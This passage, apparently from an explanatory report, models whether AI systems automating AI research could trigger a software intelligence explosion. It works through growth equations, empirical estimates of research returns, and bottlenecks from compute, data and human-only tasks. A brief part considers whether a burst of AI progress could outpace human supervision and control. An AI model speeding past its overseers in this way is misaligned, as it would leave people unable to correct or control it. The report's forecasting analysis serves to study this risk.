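| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 2.3 months | 26 months | 2.6 months |
| equal to β | equal to λ | 1 | 4.5 months | 36 months | 3.6 months |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 51 months | 163 months | 16.3 months |

An r above 1 does not by itself mean that software will improve enormously within days or weeks. In the top row, progress accelerates from the first day, but after a year the software is only about 13 times as efficient, compared with about six times without any acceleration. Chan and colleagues use the same numbers to calculate when research would run ten times as fast as at the start. That takes between eight and nine doublings, or about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

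If each doubling kept taking less time in this way, infinitely many of them would fit into 19 months. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good. Ord compares such results to singularities in physical theories, which often show where a theory must break down because something it leaves out becomes dominant. An equation like this one could still correctly describe much of the improvement before that point.

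Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. In the bottom row, r is 0.5, and without an initial speed-up the eight doublings take more than 13 years. With a tenfold speed-up, the first doubling takes two weeks, and the software is 128 times as efficient after a little over 11 months. The same gain would have taken more than two and a half years at the pace before automation. Only the eighth doubling, which takes five months, is slower than doublings were before automation.

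Forethought gives a milder example with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month. Each later doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly estimates that leading AI systems were improving by a similar amount each year as of early 2025, including the gains from more and better chips. But the improvement in this example would start from systems that could already do all AI research.

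An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but it doesn't guarantee that people would have time to respond. If AI becomes dangerous within the first hundredfold improvement, a burst of progress that later dies away could be as hard to control as an explosion. If it becomes dangerous only after much more improvement, r matters more, because each doubling takes longer than the last when r is below 1 but not when r is above 1.

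### Why r does not fix the pace

Three rows of the table have the same r but different timelines. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, which can also be written as

λ − β = λ × (1 − 1/r)

The part in brackets determines whether progress accelerates or slows, and λ determines how strongly. With a λ of 1.40, research is almost nine times as fast after the 256-fold improvement as it was at the start. With a λ of 0.5 and the same r, it is only about twice as fast. People who agree about r might therefore still disagree about whether to call the result an explosion.

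The value of 1.40 is doubtful, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Many versions of the model exclude this. In Ord's account of the model, λ can't be greater than 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. Ho and Whitfill also call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They say their data are too limited to estimate λ and β well separately, but they hope the ratio of the two is more reliable.

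Chan and colleagues' timeline depends on the difference between the exponents as well as their ratio, so it relies on the less reliable numbers. With an r of 1.39, the 256-fold improvement takes 20 months instead of 17 if λ is 1, the highest value that Ord's version allows, and 26 months if λ is 0.5. These corrections are modest over eight doublings, but they grow with the size of the improvement. With a λ of 0.5, the point at which the equation predicts infinite progress moves from 19 months to about four years.

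### From more researchers to faster research

The exponent λ also determines how much research speeds up at the moment when AI takes it over. If the amount of research labour jumps and nothing else changes, the speed of progress rises by

initial speed-up = (new labour ÷ old labour)^λ

If automation gives a company 1,000 times as much research labour as before, research becomes about 32 times as fast when λ is 0.5 and ten times as fast when λ is one third, as in the last column of the table. The formula gives the total speed-up from the human workforce to the final one, so if AI takes over gradually, most of that speed-up may come before it takes over the last human task.

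The initial speed-up can matter more than r. If λ and r are both 0.5, a 32-fold initial speed-up cuts the time for a 256-fold improvement from 163 months to about five. The same improvement takes 17 months in Chan and colleagues' accelerating case, which includes no initial speed-up. With λ still at 0.5 and an r of 1.39, the 32-fold speed-up cuts the time from 26 months to about 25 days. A takeoff lasting weeks is therefore possible in this model even with a moderate r, but only because research is already extremely fast when the acceleration begins.

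Forethought expects a much smaller jump. It roughly guesses that software efficiency, which it took to be doubling about every six months, would double every month or two after full automation. That is only three to six times as fast, even though the AI workforce would probably be equivalent to millions of excellent researchers. A 1,000-fold increase in labour would produce this speedup if λ were about 0.2. A shortage of compute for experiments, which the formula ignores, could also keep the jump small.

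A λ above 1 leads to absurd results here. With a λ of 1.40, 1,000 times the labour would make research almost 16,000 times as fast. Software efficiency would then double in about 12 minutes, which is too short for all but a few worthwhile experiments to finish.

Trammell argues that the problem is more general. The standard equation assumes that every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more efficiently. The factory's productivity will not double in the next ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test one improvement before starting on the next. Experiments in AI research can depend on earlier results in the same way.

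AI systems doing research may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything their colleagues know, and all can share code and records of experiments. But copies tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. Developers may eventually be able to make their AI systems more varied than any human team.

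Trammell adds a limit to the model on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better methods of dividing and combining work can raise this limit. If it rises at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology improves, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating. With this limit in the model, an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

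### More researchers or better ones

The equation treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. If better software makes AI systems cheaper to run, the company can run proportionately more of them. But much software progress makes it cheaper to *train* a system of a given ability, and companies usually use the savings to train a more capable system. To keep E proportional to A, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a system trained with twice the efficiency is worth twice as many researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable, because perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

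Ho and Whitfill generalise the model by making effective research labour proportional to A^c instead of A. Progress then accelerates if c × λ is greater than β. With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1, progress slows down if c is 1, as in the bottom row of the table, but accelerates if c is above 2, meaning that doubling the software level more than quadruples effective research labour. The usual r is therefore too low if the value of better researchers rises steeply enough. But it could also be too high, because intelligence has plausibly improved much more slowly than efficiency, and a model that measures progress in intelligence might show lower returns.

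For these reasons, Ord says that models of this kind describe an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. He regards the result as something like a lower bound, because AI systems that could multiply their numbers could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful. But he warns that even unlimited efficiency might not produce a system that is better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and many tasks have no such answers.

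This gap affects the argument that control must come first, because that argument concerns AI going from slightly to vastly superhuman intelligence. A 256-fold improvement in efficiency could give a company 256 times as many slightly superhuman researchers, none of them cleverer than before. They could do an enormous amount of work, which people would struggle to supervise. But the equation doesn't include how quickly that work would improve intelligence, so we can't conclude from it that they would soon build something vastly more intelligent.

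### How long the acceleration could last

The equation also assumes that λ and β stay constant. Forethought uses it because people tend to find the easier ideas first, and each idea usually improves a technology by some percentage. Similarly, the costs of solar panels and transistors have fallen over several decades by a steady percentage with each doubling of total production. Forethought admits this evidence is indirect. Economists developed the model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but automated AI research could multiply the workforce by thousands within a few years.

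Eventually r must fall below 1, because there is a limit to what any software can do with a given set of chips. Close to that limit, r would be nearly 0 and extra research would achieve almost nothing. Suppose that λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01 until the software has doubled four times, and that r then drops below 1. Research would by then be about three times as fast as at the start, and would get no faster. For research to become ten times as fast, the software would have to improve about 370-fold before r dropped below 1.

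Nobody knows how far AI can improve before reaching a limit, but Forethought sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human level. Humans are presumably the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, but that doesn't make them the cleverest possible. Training AI systems that can do all AI research will probably also take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, so training could become much more efficient. Forethought adds that the sooner AI automates research, the more likely it is that r will still be above 1, because more of the easy ideas will be left to find.

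World population is an example of an acceleration that ended. Davidson and colleagues list its doublings since the year 0, when there were about 200 million people. The first took 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and had more ideas about how to grow it, and the extra food supported more people. But since the 1960s, greater output has no longer made the population grow faster. Growth has slowed, mainly because people have chosen to have fewer children, not because they ran out of food.

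A company could likewise decide not to turn better software into more AI researchers. If it kept research labour constant, E would no longer rise with A, and for any β above 0 the growth rate would fall as the software improved. With a β of 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. The company would have to limit the quality of its AI researchers as well as their number, since better ones also add to E. Forethought suggests that governments might aim for a constant rate of progress, tightening restrictions when AI improved too quickly and relaxing them when it slowed, much as many countries did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

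## How large are the returns to AI research in practice?

Automated AI research keeps accelerating only if r, the number of software doublings that each doubling of research effort produces, is above 1. Sceptics expect r to be lower, because progress in other fields has taken steadily more effort. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress in computer chips, farming and medicine took more and more researchers.

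Bloom and colleagues found the same for the American economy as a whole. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) calculate from their data that productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research input grew by 5.15 per cent a year. Over those 66 years, research input rose nearly 30-fold, while productivity rose only about two and a half times. Dividing the annual growth rate of productivity by that of research input gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives 0.32.

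If AI software had an r of 0.3, each doubling would take about ten times as much work as the one before, with only twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it would take about five times as long. Sceptics can reasonably treat this as the default for AI, since AI researchers have also already made some of the easiest discoveries, which can't be made again. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

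But ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. Computer chips are the clearest case. Forethought cites an estimate by Tom Davidson that each doubling of total research spending on computing hardware has halved the cost of computing about seven times. For the graphics chips used in AI, the figure between 2006 and 2022 was about five. Davidson's figures may be too high, but they would have to be too high by a factor of five or more to bring r down to 1. Chip companies needed more and more researchers because they were making progress so quickly.

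Erdil and his co-authors also doubt the low figure for the whole economy. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that the 66 years of data amount to only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not even rule out statistically that research input, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. If it did have an effect, r is about 0.25, and the data are enough to place it well below 1. The economy as a whole therefore probably has low returns, but a single technology can have much higher ones, as chips do.

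### A worked estimate

When software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. Ho and Whitfill provide the numbers for one such calculation, using OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their growth rates are logarithmic, so doubling every year is a rate of 0.69.

On this scale, the efficiency of training language models grew by about 1.1 a year, which means that it tripled. OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85, or about 2.3 times a year. If staff are the only research input,

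r = 1.1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.29

But OpenAI's researchers also had more compute every year. The company's spending on it grew by 1.3 on the same scale, or about 3.7 times a year. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of what the company spends on research, and they give it the same weight in the total research input. This input then grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 a year, so

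r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96

Both calculations use the same software and the same company. Changing only the definition of research input moves r from one side of 1 to the other.

### Chess, computer vision and language models

The best data come from computer chess. Volunteers have continually improved Stockfish, a free chess program, since before 2013. They estimate how much each improvement raises the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. They also know how much the rating rises when the program has more computing time, so Erdil and colleagues could convert each improvement into an equivalent increase in computing time. A gain of about 99 Elo points is equivalent to doubling the computing time. For research input, Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests that the volunteers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*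 reports the resulting estimate of r as 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

In most other fields, researchers know only the average rate of progress over several years. Erdil and colleagues combined that average with counts of the people publishing in each field, starting from deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β. Their central estimates, as Forethought lists them, were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. None of these is far enough above 1 to be statistically significant.

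Ho and Whitfill later used a similar method with the number of papers in each field as the research input. They estimated 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Their central estimate for reinforcement learning was also above 1 but lower than for language models. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r at 1.2, based on computer vision.

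Forethought's best guess of 1 to 4 is partly a judgement, because it raises estimates like these to allow for kinds of progress that they leave out. Forethought also made a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The typical family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient a year, while the numbers of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of 4. This is weak evidence, because most programmers and graduates never work on new algorithms.

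| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Forethought | AI software in general | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

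The range for chess is a 95 per cent interval that Tadepalli calculated from the standard error, while Ho and Whitfill give 90 per cent intervals. Three of the six rows concern the same field, so they are not independent evidence.

### Progress that came from more compute

Compute for AI grew quickly during the years these estimates cover. If we divide software progress by the growth in labour alone, we credit researchers with whatever the extra compute contributed, and the estimate of r is too high. This matters especially for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays constant.

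Forethought lowers its best guess to between about 0.5 and 2 for this reason. Ho and Whitfill consider a larger correction. If compute supplies two thirds of research input and stops growing, a larger AI workforce can increase only the other third, and r falls to a third of its value. Their estimate of r would drop from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. The size of the correction depends on how well AI researchers could make up for a shortage of compute, which historical data do not show.

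Compute can inflate r in another way, because some discoveries help mainly large models. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Together, the changes they tested made training only about 8 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better data, brought the total to 76 times.

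Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared models of different sizes. In 2017, researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older kind of network called an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute companies used in 2023, they found that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes explain 88 per cent of the gain that they could account for.

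Efficiency can therefore appear to grow even when nobody has discovered anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains larger and larger models with an unchanged modern design. Its models become 63 per cent more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, but don't improve at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. An estimate of r based on the LSTM comparison would count gains from the company's spending on compute as results of its research.

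An extreme correction, counting only the improvements that are equally useful at every scale, gives an r of about 0.1, which is too low. These improvements made training about 2.6 times as efficient over eleven years, or 9 per cent a year, and dividing that by the growth of OpenAI's staff gives r. The estimate leaves out the Transformer, which was a real discovery, and AI researchers could look for others like it. They would also start with far more compute than anyone had in 2017, so they could immediately use a new design that helps only at large scale. Such a design would be hard to recognise, though, since it might look unimpressive in a small experiment.

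The study's figure of 350-fold is itself uncertain. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and the figure comes from extending the trend to models trained with at least thousands of times as much compute. A small error in the trend for LSTMs would change the figure considerably, so the direction of the bias is more certain than its size.

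### Who counts as a researcher

To estimate research input, researchers have to decide whose work to count, and nobody knows exactly whom to include. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let information skip past some of a network's layers. These were largely inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of papers about language misses some of the research that language models rely on. Counting only OpenAI's staff would also leave out all the academics whose ideas the company has used.

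These omissions probably make r too low. A new field or company starts with few people, so its staff grows much faster than the wider community it learns from. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year. With the same tripling of software efficiency, that rate would give an r of 5.3, compared with 1.29 for OpenAI's staff alone. The true value is presumably in between, and Ho and Whitfill give a reason to favour a value nearer the lower figure. Academics can seldom test their ideas at the scale of the leading models, so many of those ideas may be of little use to the companies.

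Counting papers or authors can also bias estimates of r upward, because it misses people who train models but never publish. If their number has grown faster than the number of papers, research input has grown faster than the estimates assume, and the true r is lower. The quality of the average researcher may also have changed, but it is hard to say in which direction.

The chess estimate avoids some of these problems because nearly all the work on Stockfish goes through one public testing system. But each test also takes computer time, so the number of tests measures a mixture of labour and compute. The estimate may therefore be closer to Ho and Whitfill's calculation of 0.96 than to one that counts only people.

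### What the efficiency figures leave out

Software efficiency is no easier to measure than research effort. The size of a company's AI workforce depends on how much compute it takes to *run* an AI researcher, but most estimates of r use the compute it takes to *train* a model. The figures for reinforcement learning instead measure how much practice a system needs.

Where data exist for both, the efficiency of training AI systems and the efficiency of running them have improved at similar rates. In image recognition, running efficiency doubled every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software increases the efficiency of running a model of fixed ability about 3.2-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for training. Using running efficiency would therefore raise r slightly,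 although the 3.2 could be anything from 1.5 to 6.8. Tadepalli combines both kinds of evidence and gets an r of 1.07.

Most of the training figures also cover only *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, find better ways to instruct it and give it tools. According to Forethought, one such improvement often raises performance on particular tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase would. Because these gains multiply those from pretraining, Forethought suggests that including them could as much as double r. It adds that new abilities, which efficiency figures hardly capture, could plausibly double r again. Both are guesses, but the published estimates do largely omit these gains, which makes the estimates too low.

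Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are an important recent example. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this approach improved models by the same amount as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost much more to run. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time these models appeared in 2024. The acceleration may be smaller in areas where answers are hard to check. Ho and Whitfill's calculation would miss this acceleration because they assumed a constant rate of software progress. But faster progress implies a higher r only if research effort did not speed up by as much, and AI companies were expanding rapidly at the time.

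Even the rate of progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) concludes that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. With staff growing as fast as OpenAI's, r would be 0.8 if the compute needed halved each year, and 2.7 if it fell tenfold.

### What the ranges allow

Most of the central estimates of r are near or above 1, and most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Choosing between the estimates depends on whether good data matter more than similarity to modern AI. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, which has the best data and an r below 1. Language models are much closer to the systems that might automate AI research, but their central estimate of 1.89 is based on poor data.

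The published ranges also understate the uncertainty, because they largely ignore the biases. Holding compute constant could cut r to a half or a third of its estimated value. Including progress after pretraining and new abilities could multiply it by as much as four, if Forethought's guesses are right. These corrections are similar in size and opposite in direction, but nobody has measured either well enough to conclude that they cancel out. An r of 0.5 and an r of 2 are both plausible for AI research with constant hardware. The American economy's figure of about 0.3 is harder to defend as a default, since every central estimate for software is at least two and a half times as high.

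Errors below 1 affect the time people would have to respond much more than errors above 1 do. Suppose again that AI does all the research, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and λ is 1. The table shows how long the software would then take to become 256 times as efficient.

| r | Where the value comes from | Time for a 256-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range | 840 years |
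| 0.83 | Computer chess | 5.2 years |
| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden's central value | 25 months |
| 1.89 | Language models | 15 months |
| 3.6 | Top of Davidson and Houlden's range | 11 months |

Tripling r from 1.2 to 3.6 shortens the climb by only 14 months, because the first few doublings take most of the time in either case. Reducing r from 1.2 to 0.4 adds centuries. A reliable estimate well below 1 would therefore be strong evidence against a rapid climb. An estimate of 0.83, the figure for chess, would be much less reassuring, because with a tenfold initial speed-up the software would still improve 256-fold in about six months.

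### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think analysts have already learned most of what they can about r from the existing data. Labour, compute and the quality of training data increased together, so better statistical methods can do little to separate their effects. In an experiment, researchers can change one of these and keep the others constant.

One proposed experiment would randomly assign researchers different amounts of compute and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. If the groups with little compute found almost as many improvements as the rest, dividing r by three would be far too pessimistic. If they found hardly any, a huge AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips might not achieve much more than a small one.

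Ho and Whitfill also ask whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could make most of their discoveries with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in a study published the same month, with mixed results. A collection of minor improvements was worth about the same at every size they tested, so small experiments would have measured their value correctly. But small experiments would have greatly underestimated the Transformer, which mattered more than all the minor improvements combined.

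Another set of experiments would measure how much software progress comes from better data instead of better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if data turned out to be the main source, but they would not rule one out, because AI systems can also improve data, for example by filtering it or writing new training problems.

One reader of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research. The reader proposed studying what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty in learning on the job. That could help predict when AI will take over the research, but r concerns what happens afterwards. Ho and Whitfill themselves acknowledge a more serious limitation. Testing whether an algorithm works at the scale of the leading models requires a training run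 of that size, and only a few organisations have enough compute for one.

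## Could compute, data or tasks left to humans hold progress back?

A company that automated its research might have millions of AI researchers, but it would have no more chips to test their ideas, or data to train its models, than before. Some jobs might still need people. Any of these could become a *bottleneck*, an input or task that limits progress no matter how plentiful the others are. Estimates of r cannot rule this out, because most come from years when compute and data grew along with labour.

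### Substitutes and complements

A bakery with one oven gains little by hiring a hundred bakers, because they have to queue for the oven. Bakers and ovens are *complements*, since each is of little use without enough of the other. Bakers and kneading machines are *substitutes*, because a bakery with plenty of machines needs fewer bakers.

Economists measure this difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a business changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If bakers' wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of kneading machines, and a bakery responds by using 20 per cent more machines per baker, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

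In AI research, the two inputs are cognitive labour, L, and compute for experiments, K. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine them with a standard formula:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling that depends only on compute. The table shows the factor by which research effort would rise with compute held constant. It assumes that compute is initially two thirds of research input, the share Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI.

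| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 3.0 | 126 | no limit |

With a σ of 0.5, a company that replaced thousands of people with millions of AI researchers would get only 1.5 times as much research effort. With a σ of 2, the same thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort more than a hundredfold.

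How high r must be for an explosion also depends on σ. If labour and compute are substitutes, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is 1 and compute is two thirds of the input, r has to exceed 3, which is the same as Ho and Whitfill's correction of dividing r by three. If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

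### Compute for experiments

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 of staff numbers, pay, computing prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably substitutes.

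Their simpler model uses the total amount of compute for research and gives a σ of 2.58, so a company could easily make up for a shortage of compute with more or better researchers. The other model uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

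The answers differ because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Models grew so quickly that the price of a test close to the size of the largest one rose even relative to researchers' pay. Meanwhile, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Judged against the falling price of computing, that growing share suggests that compute can substitute for researchers, but judged against the rising price of a large experiment, it suggests that the companies cannot do without compute.

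Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the σ in their simpler model fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is the main input in the second model. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

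The ratio is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the model with large experiments. If total compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest training runs should have changed σ little, but it lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. This test is weaker than it looks because they calculated research compute from training compute. The same figures therefore appear on both sides of the second model's equation, which made a large change likely anyway.

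### Do useful experiments have to grow?

The two models differ on whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs to be useful. If they must, better software does not relieve the shortage of compute. Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms. It can now run twice as many experiments at the old level of performance, but its best model has also improved, and testing ideas for that model takes as much compute as before. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of such tests stays the same while the AI workforce multiplies. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion would not be possible in this case, but they say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow.

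AI researchers might learn about large models from small ones. If experiments at a thousandth of the full size were reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Researchers already make some predictions from very small training runs, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve them. But a single improvement in prediction would raise the limit that compute places on progress only once. To keep raising it, AI researchers would have to learn to predict from ever smaller runs. The Transformer is a discouraging precedent, since small experiments would have greatly undervalued it.

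AIs doing research could also get more out of each experiment by choosing better ones, catching errors in the code before a run starts and stopping failures early. If a laboratory learns nothing from nine in ten of its experiments, it could learn ten times as much from the same chips with perfect judgement. This gain also has a limit, but a tenfold acceleration would be enormous.

Some ideas hardly need experiments. A programmer who rewrites the code that runs on a chip can check within minutes whether it gives the same results faster. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found improvements which cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. But many such gains are small or have a low upper limit. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

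Together these methods could speed up progress a lot at first, because their gains multiply. They are weaker evidence that progress would keep accelerating without new chips, because the gains from each method seem likely to run out.

A shortage of compute for *training* could be a separate obstacle. If the best new algorithms help mainly at large scale, a company needs large training runs to benefit from them, however easily it discovers them. In an extreme model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms improve AI only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Beyond that limit, new algorithms add nothing until the company buys more chips. The real limit is presumably less abrupt, and nobody knows how far today's training runs are from it.

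### Tasks left to people

A company with plenty of compute could still have to wait for people to do the tasks AI can't do. Tadepalli models research as a large collection of tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

The usual growth equation merges capability and efficiency, so it treats enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. In Tadepalli's model, no amount of work on some tasks can fully replace work on the others, so a software intelligence explosion needs rapid progress in both capability and efficiency.

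Greater efficiency alone fails because people become the bottleneck. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort by no more than

1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, research effort can rise at most about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90 per cent. If σ were 0, the limits would be twofold and tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. In either case, once AI's tasks take almost no resources, reducing those resources further hardly helps.

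Greater capability alone can't keep AI progress from slowing, because a company has to spread its compute over more tasks as its AI systems learn to do them. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and has enough compute for AI systems to do the work of another 1,000. However many tasks these systems learn, the total can't exceed the work of 2,000 researchers. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so a workforce of that size makes slower and slower progress. Efficiency gains let the same compute do the work of more researchers, which enlarges the workforce as population growth does in an economy.

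In this model, AI never takes over every task. An explosion can still happen if the share of tasks left to people shrinks quickly enough, because the ceiling on research effort then rises faster than ideas get harder to find.

#### The calibration

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, and both must be above 1. The efficiency return is the usual r. The capability return is how many times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

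Since no one has a full list of research tasks, Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. On METR's tests, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which means its natural logarithm has grown by 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this logarithmic growth to better software and the rest to more compute.

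The next step is to convert longer horizons into a larger share of automated work. METR's tasks include many short ones and fewer long ones, and Tadepalli summarises how quickly the long ones thin out with an exponent of 1.31. At that value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. Research staff grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.86 a year, so

capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

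The 0.39 is 1 − σ. Tadepalli's own figure is 3.45, so each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold. The efficiency return is only 1.07, so slightly slower growth in efficiency would prevent an explosion.

To allow for errors in these inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges based on published estimates.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
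| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the data describe past AI development, in which people did most of the research. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws.

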